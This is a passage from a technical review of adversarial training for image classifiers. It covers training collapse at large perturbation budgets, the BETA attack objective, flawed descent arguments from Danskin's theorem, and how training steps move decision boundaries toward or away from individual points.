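| 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 58.36% | 41.13% |
| 28/255 | 10.00% | 10.00% | 50.07% | 34.61% |
| 32/255 | 10.00% | 10.00% | 38.80% | 24.96% |

At 24/255, networks trained with a fixed budget were about as accurate as random guessing. At 28/255 and 32/255, they scored exactly 10% under every attack, as a classifier would if it predicted the same class for every image. Increasing the budget during training prevented all three failures, but made little difference at 8/255, where a fixed budget already works.

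The same pattern appeared on MNIST. A network trained with a fixed budget of 0.45 had 11.35% accuracy, with or without an attack. Training with a growing budget raised accuracy to 98.89% on clean images and 87.28% under attack at a test budget of 0.4.

These results fit the prediction, but others are harder to explain with the theorem alone. The network trained at a fixed 20/255 ended with 61% clean accuracy, although only 15.66% of test images withstood attacks at 20/255. The budget therefore exceeded most margins even at the end, and almost certainly more of them at the start, yet training worked. The theorem implies that margins may shrink when the budget is too large, but it doesn't predict how many will or explain why training works at 20/255 and fails at 24/255.

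The growing-budget result may come from networks saved before the budget reached its full size, because Ding and colleagues kept the version of each network that had the largest average margin on held-out images.

### Could optimisation difficulty explain the collapse?

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) explains failures at large budgets without reference to individual margins. It proves that, once the budget is large enough, a linear classifier's adversarial loss is lowest when all its weights are zero. This makes it a constant classifier, which gives every input the same scores.

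With two classes, this follows from the formula for a linear classifier's worst-case score. Let $s$ be the dual norm of the weights. The adversarial cross-entropy of point $i$ is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{s(\epsilon - R_i)}\right).$$

At $s = 0$, every point's loss is $\log 2$, and its derivative with respect to $s$ is $(\epsilon - R_i)/2$. The loss is convex in $s$, so increasing the weights from zero can lower the average loss only if the average margin exceeds the budget $\epsilon$, counting the margins of misclassified points as negative. If no boundary has an average margin above $\epsilon$, the constant classifier is the best one available. As in the one-dimensional example, flattening the scores lowers the loss on vulnerable points, but here the flattening continues until the scores no longer depend on the input.

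Deep networks have no equivalent theorem, but Liu and colleagues saw signs of similar behaviour. In the first 2,000 updates of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, larger budgets led to smaller gradients, kept the weights closer to their random starting values, and slowed the fall in training error. ReLU networks can also get stuck when units die. A unit that always outputs zero is insensitive to perturbations, so adversarial training favours such dead units. If every unit in a layer dies, the output becomes constant and no gradient reaches the layers before it. Liu and colleagues saw this mainly in narrow networks with large budgets.

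Gradually increasing the budget during training helps here too. On MNIST at a budget of 0.4, it cut the error under PGD from 8.6% to 6.7% and made training less sensitive to the learning rate. Gradually increasing the learning rate instead had no similar benefit. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) trains at half the budget in the first epochs and cites this kind of optimisation difficulty as the reason. The success of an increasing budget therefore isn't evidence for one explanation over the other, since both predict it.

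A sudden jump to a large budget is a better test. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) asked whether learning at large budgets is impossible or just hard when training starts from random weights. When they started from random weights, the training loss hardly fell, and changing the architecture, optimiser or learning rate made little difference. They then switched a CIFAR-10 network already trained at 8/255 directly to 32/255, and the training loss dropped substantially within five epochs.

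The resulting network had 33% clean accuracy and 16% accuracy under PGD at 32/255. A standard network trained at 8/255 had 87% clean accuracy and 1% accuracy at 32/255. Nearly all margins were therefore probably far below the new budget before the jump, but training still enlarged a good number of them past it. Many others seem to have shrunk, since accuracy at 8/255 was 28%, compared with 53% for the standard network. This is what one would expect if training can still enlarge a margin that is smaller than the budget but is no longer guaranteed to.

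Shaeiri and colleagues also plotted the adversarial loss along a straight line from the initial to the final weights of MNIST networks. The curve became non-convex at large budgets when training started from random weights, so gradient descent might not reach the low-loss weights. It was close to convex when training started from robust weights. Optimisation difficulty explains the collapse at least as well as the theorem does, and also explains why the starting weights matter so much.

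The evidence isn't entirely consistent. Growing the budget from zero worked for Shaeiri and colleagues on MNIST, but none of the several schedules they tried worked on CIFAR-10. Ding and colleagues succeeded on CIFAR-10 with a different network. The 16% figure also comes from PGD alone. On MNIST, one of Shaeiri and colleagues' networks scored 80% at a budget of 0.5, where good accuracy is impossible, until stronger attacks reduced its score to 20% or less.

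A constant classifier may also be hard to beat at such budgets. It gets 10% robust accuracy, while the networks that Ding and colleagues rescued, tested at their own training budgets, got 9.66% at 24/255, 7.62% at 28/255 and 6.88% at 32/255 on the test images. Some of the collapses may therefore be close to the best result that training at these budgets can achieve on new images, although the rescued networks are much more useful at smaller budgets.

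Larger networks don't seem to solve the problem. In experiments on three CIFAR-10 classes, *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) found that adversarial training at larger budgets generally ended with the same loss as random guessing. A larger network helped only at the smallest budget tested, where zero loss was theoretically possible.

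The collapse doesn't always require a large budget. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (2025) describes attempts to train detectors that separate real photographs from generated ones. At a budget of 8/255, the PGD training loss stayed around 0.69, or $\log 2$, the loss a two-class network gets by giving both classes equal probability. Training also failed with smaller budgets. A budget that works for recognising objects can be too large for a task that depends on fainter details.

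Fine-tuning shows the influence of the starting weights most clearly. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) took networks pretrained on ordinary images and adversarially trained them on new tasks. With a fixed budget of 4/255, a Swin transformer reached only 7.7% clean accuracy classifying aircraft models, and its accuracy barely changed for the first 30 of 50 epochs. When they instead trained with no attack for the first 12 epochs and then increased the budget until epoch 37, clean accuracy rose to 73.8%, and robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 4.8% to 32.0%.

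Switching abruptly from no attack to the full budget was unstable. Unless the switch came early, accuracy fell back to its initial level and didn't recover. Shaeiri and colleagues likewise found that ordinarily trained weights were a poor starting point for large budgets, although a fourfold jump worked from weights trained at 8/255. The outcome may depend on how far the budget exceeds the existing margins. Ordinary training leaves margins close to zero, so even 4/255 is many times larger than most of them.

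Robust pretraining had a similar effect in the experiments of Ngnawé and colleagues. On the aircraft task at a fixed 4/255, a vision transformer with robust pretraining reached 63.0% clean and 43.3% robust accuracy, while one with ordinary pretraining reached 6.4% and 2.8%. Robust pretraining gives the network larger margins, but it may also move the weights to a region where gradient descent works better. Separating these effects would require measuring the margins of individual training points as a network collapses. Ngnawé and colleagues observed that the clean and adversarial losses pull the weights in different directions near an ordinary pretrained network, but they leave a mathematical theory of the failure as an open problem.

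## Does a lower adversarial loss mean fewer successful attacks?

It does if the loss is low enough and the attack really finds the highest loss in the ball. At a misclassified input, the true class has at most half the probability, so the cross-entropy is at least $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Every point that an attacker can defeat therefore has an adversarial loss of at least 0.69, which gives

$$\text{share of points an attacker can defeat} \;\le\; \frac{\text{average adversarial loss}}{\log 2}.$$

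An average loss of 0.1 means attacks can succeed on at most 14% of the points. If the average is above 0.69, the bound exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

In practice, the loss can be a poor guide to robustness. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with several PGD step sizes. The finished networks differed in robustness, but their losses on the perturbed images from the last epoch had almost the same distribution. A better indicator was how close each perturbation $\delta$ had come to a local maximum of the loss. With $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, they measured this as

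$$c = \epsilon \|g\|_1 - \delta \cdot g,$$

which is how much further the loss could rise inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball if it were linear. In the more robust networks, $c$ was more often close to zero. However, using FGSM for the first 20 epochs and PGD afterwards gave a more robust network than using PGD throughout, so a stronger attack isn't always better early in training.

Adversarial training has two problems even if the attack always finds the input with the highest loss in the ball. The classifier may classify that input correctly, and an update that lowers the loss there may raise it elsewhere in the ball.

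### How an attacker can pick a harmless input

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trace the problem to having the defender minimize and the attacker maximize the same surrogate loss. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the classification error. Lowering it therefore limits the error, but an attacker may raise it without causing any error.

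Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can reach two inputs. At the first, the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09, and the remaining eight 0.10 each. Its prediction is correct, with a cross-entropy of 2.21. At the second, it gives the true class 0.49 and a rival 0.51, so it misclassifies the input even though the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses the first input and fails, although the second would have succeeded.

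Both losses lie between 0.69 and 2.30, a range in which cross-entropy alone doesn't determine whether a prediction is right. With 1,000 classes, the range extends to 6.91. With two classes the range disappears, because cross-entropy depends only on the logit margin, so the input with the highest loss also has the lowest logit margin.

The problem can occur even in a linear classifier. Robey and colleagues consider three classes with scores $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$, and the point $(0, -1)$, which belongs to class 1. Its $\ell_2$ margin is 0.71, so it is vulnerable at a budget of 0.8. Two perturbations of that length give the following results:

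| Perturbation | Scores for classes 1, 2, 3 | Prediction | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.8) | 0.20, 0, 0 | Class 1 (right) | 0.97 |
| (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | Class 3 (wrong) | 0.92 |

The first perturbation has the highest cross-entropy in the ball. It narrows the true class's lead over both wrong classes, but the true class stays ahead. The second puts class 3 ahead of the true class but lowers class 2, so the two wrong classes have less total probability than under the first. Even a perfect cross-entropy attack would therefore fail to get this point misclassified.

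Robey and colleagues conclude that training on such perturbations doesn't guarantee any improvement in robustness. This is true when the loss drops only slightly, but a large enough drop still helps, because the bound at the start of this section also applies to an attacker who maximises cross-entropy.

### BETA and its results

Robey and colleagues' remedy is to give the attacker a separate objective, the largest gap between a wrong class's score and the true class's score:

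$$\max_{j \neq y} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \left[ z^j(x + \delta) - z^y(x + \delta) \right].$$

If this maximum is positive, the perturbation that attains it produces an adversarial example, and if it is negative, the ball contains none. Their Best Targeted Attack (BETA) runs a separate multi-step attack towards each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest gap. The weight update then lowers the cross-entropy at that perturbation, as in standard adversarial training.

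The comparison of the two kinds of training used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with ten attack steps and a budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracies for the best checkpoint, chosen on held-out images, and for the last one. APGD is one of the PGD versions in AutoAttack.

| Training | Checkpoint | Clean | 10-step PGD | 10-step BETA | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Best | 83.71% | 46.74% | 43.64% | 44.36% |
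| PGD | Last | 83.21% | 39.90% | 40.21% | 42.62% |
| BETA | Best | 85.37% | 45.67% | 44.54% | 44.32% |
| BETA | Last | 85.30% | 45.39% | 44.36% | 44.12% |

On the best PGD-trained checkpoint, BETA found adversarial examples for at least 3% of the images on which PGD had failed. Some of this may be because BETA makes nine attempts per image instead of one. On the last PGD-trained checkpoint, BETA was slightly weaker than PGD, so the harmless-input problem doesn't always make a measurable difference.

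BETA training did better at the last checkpoint, with 45.39% accuracy under PGD compared with 39.90%. But the best checkpoints were nearly equal under APGD, at 44.32% and 44.36%. Someone who already uses early stopping would gain little robustness from BETA training, although its clean accuracy was 1.7 points higher.

BETA also takes much more computation than PGD training. With ten classes, taking ten steps towards each of the nine wrong ones requires 90 forward and backward passes per batch, and the weight update requires one more. Ten-step PGD training requires eleven in total. The number of attacks grows with the number of classes, to 99 per image on CIFAR-100 and 999 on ImageNet. Five-step BETA still takes about four times as many passes as ten-step PGD training, and its best checkpoint had only 41.44% accuracy under APGD, compared with 45.27% for twenty-step BETA.

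BETA is more practical as a test of finished networks. On nine networks from RobustBench, 30 steps of BETA came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack and ran about five times faster. But AutoAttack already includes a targeted attack based on score differences, and when limited to 30 steps, that attack was at least as strong as BETA on all nine networks. So cross-entropy's weakness affects published robust accuracies less than it affects training, where cross-entropy is still the usual choice.

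### Does BETA remove robust overfitting?

Robey and colleagues argue that robust overfitting, the late decline in robust accuracy on test images, results from giving the attacker the wrong surrogate loss. Their main evidence is that accuracy under PGD attack fell by 6.8 points between the best and last checkpoints in PGD training, but by only 0.3 points in BETA training.

The size of this difference depends on the attack. Under APGD, the PGD-trained network lost only 1.7 points. That figure is suspect because APGD is supposed to be the stronger attack, yet it reduced the last checkpoint's accuracy only to 42.62%, while 40-step PGD reduced it to 39.45%. APGD must have missed many adversarial examples here. If we use the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks, BETA training still leads by 4.7 points at the last checkpoint, compared with 0.7 at the best one.

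BETA training seems to have greatly reduced robust overfitting in this setting, but the explanation is less convincing. Extra data and weight perturbation also reduce robust overfitting, without changing the attacker's objective. Two-class problems are a cleaner test because both objectives lead to the same input. In the two-digit experiment by Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, sign descent avoided robust overfitting, but gradient descent apparently did not. If so, the wrong surrogate can't be the only cause of robust overfitting.

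### Is cross-entropy the right loss for the defender?

Minimizing a valid upper bound on the error may not produce the best classifier. Theorists therefore ask whether a surrogate loss is consistent, meaning that the error approaches its lowest possible value whenever the average loss does. Calibration is a related condition checked at individual inputs. In ordinary classification the two are equivalent, and cross-entropy satisfies both.

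Cross-entropy can be inconsistent under attack even with two classes. Suppose every input is equally likely to belong to either class, and the attacker can move any input to any other. A classifier that scores every input +0.01 always predicts the positive class. It is wrong half the time, which is the lowest possible error rate here, and its average loss is 0.693.

If the score changes to −0.01 on some of the inputs, the attacker can move every positive example to an input with a negative score and every negative example to one with a positive score. The error then rises to 100%, but the average adversarial loss rises only to 0.698. Shrinking the scores towards zero brings the loss arbitrarily close to its minimum, while the error stays at 100%.

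BETA doesn't solve this problem, because the attacker already finds the worst inputs and the defender still minimises cross-entropy. The example is extreme, since most photographs have a clear label, but it is more relevant when the budget is large enough for attackers to turn images from different classes into the same input.

Robey and colleagues review the theory on this question. Bao and colleagues in 2020 and Meunier and colleagues in 2022 claimed that no convex surrogate is calibrated for linear models under attack, although some non-convex surrogates are. Two-class cross-entropy is convex in the logit margin. Awasthi and colleagues challenged this claim about convex surrogates in 2021 and extended the analysis beyond linear models. Frank and Niles-Weed proved further consistency results for two classes in 2023. TRADES was designed to have an approximately calibrated loss, but Robey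 and colleagues argue that the loss is no longer calibrated because one of its terms is approximated.

### Danskin's theorem and the missing condition

The other problem concerns the weight update. Write $f(\theta)$ for the adversarial loss of one point, and $\Delta^*$ for the set of perturbations in the ball that attain it. If the loss is smooth in the weights, Danskin's theorem from the 1960s gives the rate at which $f$ changes when the weights move in a direction $h$:

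$$f'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta^*} \; h \cdot \nabla_\theta \, \ell(x + \delta, y; \theta).$$

If there is only one worst perturbation, the gradient of the adversarial loss is the gradient of the ordinary loss at that perturbation. A small enough step against this gradient lowers the adversarial loss. This is the usual justification for treating the attacker's perturbation as a constant during the weight update.

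Mądry and colleagues went further in an appendix, stating as a corollary that a step against the gradient at any worst perturbation lowers the adversarial loss, as long as that gradient isn't zero. They correctly show that moving the weights along the gradient raises the loss, then infer that moving them the opposite way lowers it. With several worst perturbations, that inference fails because the loss can rise in both directions. Maini and colleagues also give the gradient formula without requiring a unique maximum.

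Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, pointed out the error and gave a counterexample. Their co-author Volkan Cevher teaches a simpler one in the lecture course *Mathematics of Data* (2023), with a single weight $\theta$, a perturbation $\delta$ between −1 and 1, and a loss of $\theta\delta$. The adversarial loss is $|\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$ every perturbation gives the same loss, and the gradient with respect to $\theta$ at $\delta = 1$ is 1. A step against this gradient makes $\theta$ negative, which raises the adversarial loss.

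No step could have helped there, because $\theta = 0$ is already the minimum. But the same thing can happen when a better step exists. Suppose a point has two worst perturbations, and near the current weights $a = b = 0$ their losses are

$$\ell_1 = 1 + 3a + b \quad \text{and} \quad \ell_2 = 1 - 2a + b.$$

A gradient step on $\ell_1$ with a learning rate of 0.05 moves the weights to $(-0.15, -0.05)$. The first loss falls to 0.5, but the second rises to 1.25, so the adversarial loss increases from 1 to 1.25. A smaller learning rate reduces the increase but doesn't prevent it.

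Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which finds several worst perturbations, takes the shortest weighted average of their gradients, and steps in the opposite direction. In this example, the gradients are $(3, 1)$ and $(-2, 1)$, and weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give the shortest average, $(0, 1)$. Lowering $b$ by 0.05 reduces both losses to 0.95.

### What one update does to the margin

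The three-class point from earlier also has two equally bad perturbations if the attacker maximises the score gap. The perturbation $(0.57, 0.57)$ changes the prediction to class 3, and its mirror image $(-0.57, 0.57)$ changes it to class 2. The next table gives the point's margin after one cross-entropy update of the classifier's weights, with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Perturbation used for the update | Margin before | Margin after |
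|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.8), highest cross-entropy | 0.707 | 0.714 |
| (0.57, 0.57), largest score gap | 0.707 | 0.704 |
| Average of the updates for both largest-gap perturbations | 0.707 | 0.724 |

Training on one successful attack moves the boundary with class 3 farther from the point but brings the boundary with class 2 closer, so the margin shrinks. The harmless input gives a better update because it treats both wrong classes equally. The best update uses both successful attacks. Robey and colleagues describe a smooth version of BETA that would do this by training on the perturbations for all the wrong classes, with more weight on those with larger score gaps.

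The damage from a single bad update may not last. After the update for class 3, the perturbation towards class 2 has the larger gap, so the next attack would use it. Together, the two updates have roughly the same effect as two averaged updates. This could be one reason standard training usually works despite the faulty corollary.

However, adversarial training may never converge when a linear classifier and an attacker take turns making their best response. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that this game has a unique pure equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, and that the classifier at that equilibrium, which training may not reach, is robust.

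### How much the descent problem matters in practice

Mądry and colleagues found that very different perturbations often have nearly the same loss in deep networks, and Cevher's seminar talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* confirms this. Exact ties are probably rare, but a real training step has a finite size, so a near tie can be enough for the step to raise the adversarial loss. If $\ell_2$ in the two-weight example had started at 0.9 instead of 1, the same step would have raised it to 1.15, still above the original adversarial loss.

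On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi improved robustness faster than PGD training early on and was more stable. The networks in this comparison had smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the values inside a network. With ReLU units and batch normalisation, PGD training still did better, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain this. In the 2023 lecture, Cevher concluded that the lack of a guaranteed descent direction doesn't seem to matter in practice.

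DDi's gains can also be misleading. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested it on a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. Accuracy under TextFooler, a word-level attack, rose from 17.8% with ordinary training to 56.5% with DDi. But the DDi model assigned nearly 100% probability to almost every prediction, which gave the attack very little signal to follow.

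Raina and colleagues traced this overconfidence to a step in DDi that rescales the combined gradient to a length of 1. Adding the same rescaling to training without adversarial examples raised accuracy under TextFooler to 47.2%. Most of the apparent gains disappeared when the attacker divided the scores by a suitable constant. This is a reason to test DDi's results on images with attacks that don't depend on the scale of the scores, though those results may not have the same flaw.

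Training can also stall when the attack fails to find any worst perturbation. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses a version of Danskin's theorem that covers the non-smooth losses of ReLU networks, and warns that a wrong solution to the attacker's problem can give a gradient of zero. In Cevher's one-weight example, an attack that stopped at $\delta = 0$ would give a zero gradient for every value of $\theta$, so training would stall even when the adversarial loss was large.

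Mądry and colleagues argued that when PGD finds only a local maximum, one can treat the attacker as confined to a smaller region where that maximum is the highest point. An update then lowers the loss at the adversarial example PGD found, but this argument gives no guarantee for the rest of the ball.

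## Do training steps protect some points at the expense of others?

All training points share one set of weights, so an update that moves the decision boundary away from one point can move it closer to another. Xu and colleagues called this conflicting dynamics. In the two training steps they examined, the boundary moved towards more than a quarter of the vulnerable points. Nobody seems to have measured whether the same points keep losing margin over a whole training run, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

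### The speed of the boundary

Xu and colleagues treat training as a continuous process in which the weights change at a rate $\theta'$. The boundary speed $s_i$ of a point $x_i$ is the rate at which its margin changes. It is positive when the boundary moves away from the point and negative when the boundary approaches.

A formula for the speed follows from two facts about the closest boundary point $\hat{x}_i$. One is that it stays on the boundary. It moves as the weights change, but its logit margin $\phi$ is always zero, so the effects of the two changes on $\phi$ must cancel:

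$$\nabla_x \phi(\hat{x}_i) \cdot \hat{x}_i' + \nabla_\theta \phi(\hat{x}_i) \cdot \theta' = 0.$$

The other fact is that no boundary point is nearer. In the $\ell_2$ norm, the line from $x_i$ to $\hat{x}_i$ therefore meets the boundary at a right angle, because otherwise a small slide along the boundary would shorten it. This line runs in the direction in which the logit margin falls fastest, which is $-\nabla_x \phi(\hat{x}_i)$. Only movement of $\hat{x}_i$ along the line changes the distance, so

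$$s_i = -\frac{\nabla_x \phi(\hat{x}_i) \cdot \hat{x}_i'}{\|\nabla_x \phi(\hat{x}_i)\|_2} = \frac{\nabla_\theta \phi(\hat{x}_i) \cdot \theta'}{\|\nabla_x \phi(\hat{x}_i)\|_2}.$$

For another norm, the dual norm goes in the denominator.

This is the division DeepFool uses, applied to a change in the logit margin. Suppose an update raises the logit margin at $\hat{x}_i$ by 0.02, and the logit margin there falls by 5 per unit of distance. An attacker then has to move the input $0.02/5 = 0.004$ further. If two boundary points tie for closest, the margin changes at the lower of their two speeds, which is why the three-class point in the previous section lost margin.

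### Every point in the batch contributes

In adversarial training, the weights move against the average gradient of the loss at the perturbed inputs $x_j + \delta_j$. Substituting this for $\theta'$ gives

$$s_i = -\frac{1}{n \, \|\nabla_x \phi(\hat{x}_i)\|_*} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \phi(\hat{x}_i) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(x_j + \delta_j, y_j; \theta),$$

where $n$ is now the number of images in the batch. Image $j$ adds to the speed of point $i$ if lowering the loss at $j$'s perturbed input also raises the logit margin at $i$'s closest boundary point. Otherwise it reduces the speed or has no effect.

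The point's own contribution is only one of the 128 terms in the sum for a typical batch. Even that term can be negative, as an earlier single-point example showed.

Similar products of gradients appear in other work on training. *Stiffness* (2019) measures how a gradient step on one image changes the loss on another, which for a small step depends on how well the two loss gradients align. *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (2023) describes adversarial training of very wide networks with a tangent kernel, a table of products of the network's output gradients. In both cases, training on one image generally changes the outputs for others. Boundary speed also converts the change in output into a change in distance.

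### An example with three points

Consider a classifier on a line that predicts the positive class when its score $ax + b$ is above zero. Let $a = 1$ and $b = 0, so the boundary is at 0. The training set has a positive point at $+2$, with margin 2, and a negative point at $-1$, with margin 1. Both points are vulnerable because their margins are smaller than the perturbation budget, which is 3.

The attacker moves each point 3 units towards the other class. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-\phi})$, and each point affects the update in proportion to its gradient weight, $1/(1 + e^{\phi})$.

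| Point | Margin | Perturbed input | Logit margin there | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, at +2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0.73 |
| Negative, at −1 | 1 | +2 | −2 | 0.88 |

The positive point's contribution raises $b$ and the negative point's lowers it, but the negative point has more weight, so $b$ falls and the boundary moves right, towards the safer point. Averaging the two contributions gives speeds of $+0.075$ for the point at $-1$ and $-0.075$ for the point at $+2$. The update also changes the slope $a$, but this doesn't immediately affect the boundary, because the score at $x = 0$ doesn't depend on the slope.

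With a second positive point added at $+2$, the positive points have a combined weight of 1.46, against 0.88 for the negative point, so the boundary moves left. The negative point, which is the most vulnerable, loses margin at a speed of 0.19, and the two safer positive points gain margin at the same speed.

With the slope fixed at 1, training on two points would end with the boundary halfway between them, at 0.5, and both margins equal to 1.5. With three points, the boundary would settle at about $-1.09$, which is past the negative point, so the classifier would get that point wrong even without an attack.

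### The budget changes the balance

The result for the three points depends on the budget, because the logistic loss gives nearly the same gradient weight to a large failure and a larger one. Once an attack has moved a point well past the boundary, its weight is close to 1 and cannot grow much more.

| Budget | Total weight of the two points at +2 | Weight of the point at −1 | Margin of the point at −1 |
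|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.27 | Grows |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.38 | Grows |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.50 | Shrinks |
| 3 | 1.46 | 0.88 | Shrinks |

Under cross-entropy without an attack, the point at $-1$ counts more than twice as much as a single point at $+2$. At a budget of 3, it counts only 1.2 times as much, so two points at $+2$ outweigh it. Under the exponential loss of the linear theorems, it would count 2.7 times as much at every budget, and its margin would always grow in this example. Cross-entropy doesn't guarantee this growth at large budgets.

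A theorem proved in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. For a linear classifier, an attack widens the gap between the gradient sizes of a point near the boundary and a point farther away. The theorem requires the budget to be smaller than the average of the two points' distances from the boundary, which is 1.5 in this example. The gap between the two gradient weights here is 0.15 without an attack, 0.24 at a budget of 1.5, and 0.15 again at a budget of 3.

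They also measured prediction errors, a stand-in for gradient size, on the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 training images. Hard images were those the network had misclassified most often during training. As the training budget rose from 0 to 8/255, the errors increased considerably on the hard images and only slightly on the easy ones. Real networks at the usual budget may therefore still give hard images extra weight. But the speed formula adds up the contributions of all images, and easy images can outnumber hard ones.

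### Measuring speeds in a real network

Xu and colleagues measured boundary speeds in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They started from two partly trained versions of the network, one trained on ordinary images and one already partly robust. They took one step of adversarial training from each and computed the speeds for the images in the batch, using FAB to find the closest boundary points.

The network used group normalisation instead of the more common batch normalisation. Batch normalisation uses the other images in the batch during training and stored averages during testing, so the boundary differs between the two. Group normalisation treats each image separately, so there is only one boundary to measure.

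Among the correctly classified images with margins below 8/255, 28.8% had negative speeds in one network and 29.4% in the other. A standard training step therefore shrinks some margins, even in a network that has already gained some robustness. Xu and colleagues saw this as a weakness of adversarial training and designed a method, DyART, that prioritizes the smallest margins.

The measurement covers only one batch and one step per network. FAB may also find a boundary point that is closest only within its neighbourhood, and the nearest part of the boundary could be moving in another direction. The formula describes an infinitely small step, so a real step could affect a curved boundary differently.

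Nobody appears to have repeated the speed measurement. Brooks and colleagues reimplemented DyART on another network and discuss conflicting dynamics, but didn't measure speeds. They suggest that an exponential loss on small margins reduces the conflict, because it raised accuracy under one version of PGD to 49.26%. The same network had 0.13% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the gain is poor evidence that any margins grew.

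### Is a negative speed a bad sign?

A negative speed can be part of a fair trade-off, as in the example with two points, where half of the speeds are negative but the smallest margin grows. In the example with three points, only a third of the speeds are negative, but the point that loses margin is the one with the smallest margin. A lower share of negative speeds can therefore go with a worse outcome for the most vulnerable point.

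Maximising the smallest margin may even require most of the others to shrink, as in the four-point example of Li and colleagues. To tell whether a training step is harmful in this sense, we would need to know whether the negative speeds occur mainly at the points with the smallest margins. The 28.8% and 29.4% figures don't show this, because a margin of 1/255 counts the same in them as one of 7/255.

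Adversarial training moved the boundary away from roughly 71% of the vulnerable points. This is considerably better than the half or so that one would expect if the updates had nothing to do with these points. The percentage doesn't show how fast the margins of the other points were shrinking.

The effect of many training steps depends on whether the same points lose margin each time. Suppose each vulnerable point had a 71% chance of gaining a little margin at each step and a 29% chance of losing the same amount, regardless of what happened before. After 100 steps, practically every margin would be larger. If instead the same 29% of points lost margin at every step, many of them would end up misclassified. The measurements of Xu and colleagues fit both possibilities.

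### Gains and losses over a whole run

On training images, most losses of margin are probably temporary, since robust accuracy on the training set keeps rising during adversarial training. A toy problem in *MemLoss* (2025), with two classes of points in the plane, shows how the boundary can move back and forth. After epoch 116, the boundary fitted that epoch's adversarial examples but no longer fitted those from epoch 115. This is only a small illustration, but it suggests that a negative speed at one step may be a poor predictor of a point's margin a few epochs later.

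The evidence of lasting losses is better for test images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares the most robust checkpoint of a run with the last one, image by image. A substantial share of the test images withstood attacks at the earlier checkpoint but not at the last, while others stayed robust. The network still correctly classified the clean versions of the images that lost robustness.

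Some of this is a selection effect, because any two checkpoints differ slightly and picking out the images that got worse will always produce a group with declining robustness. But robust overfitting lowers total robustness, so the losses must outnumber the gains.

Lee and colleagues link such losses on test images to gains on hard training images. After the learning rate dropped at epoch 100 of their PGD training run on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy began to rise on the 10,000 hardest training images and fell rapidly on the test set. Accuracy on the easiest training images didn't change. In ordinary training, test accuracy fell only marginally after the same drop.

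The timing alone doesn't prove that fitting the hard images caused the decline. Lee and colleagues tested this by removing hard images from the training set after 100 epochs, and the network ended with higher robust accuracy on the test set than one that continued with all the images. The benefit was larger than in ordinary training. This is the clearest evidence that making some points more robust can make others less robust, although the experiment measured accuracies and not margins. Unlike in the speed measurements, the points that lost robustness were not in the training set.

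Losses may also persist for whole classes. *DAFA* (2024) reports that similarity to other classes makes a class less robust. Moving the boundary between cats and dogs away from the cats, for example, brings it closer to the dogs, and many images of both classes lie near it. A class with no similar neighbours has more room on all sides. Since the similarity between classes doesn't change during training, the same images could be at a disadvantage at every step.

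### Conflict between losses is a different problem

Most recent work on conflict in adversarial training compares different losses on the same images, and doesn't compare different images. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, studied training on a mix of the clean and adversarial losses. With $g_c$ and $g_a$ for the gradients of these losses with respect to the weights, they measured conflict as

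$$\mu = \|g_c\|_2 \, \|g_a\|_2 \, (1 - \cos(g_c, g_a)).$$

They proved that an upper bound on $\mu$ grows with the square of the budget. When they trained a linear classifier to separate handwritten 1s and 2s, $\mu$ itself grew almost quadratically between $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.05 and 0.3. $\mu$ was also above zero for two ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

This quantity doesn't directly measure how much the gradients oppose each other. Two gradients of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees give $\mu = 0.5$, yet a small gradient descent step using either one lowers both losses. Lengthening the gradients also increases $\mu$, even if their directions stay the same.

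The gradients of the clean and adversarial losses can conflict even when both losses move the boundary in the same way. In the example with one positive and one negative point, both losses lower the offset $b$ at a rate of 0.15, summed over the points. But the clean loss increases the slope at a rate of 0.51, while the adversarial loss reduces it at a rate of 2.49. The two gradients point in nearly opposite directions only because of the slope, and at that moment changing the slope doesn't alter either margin.

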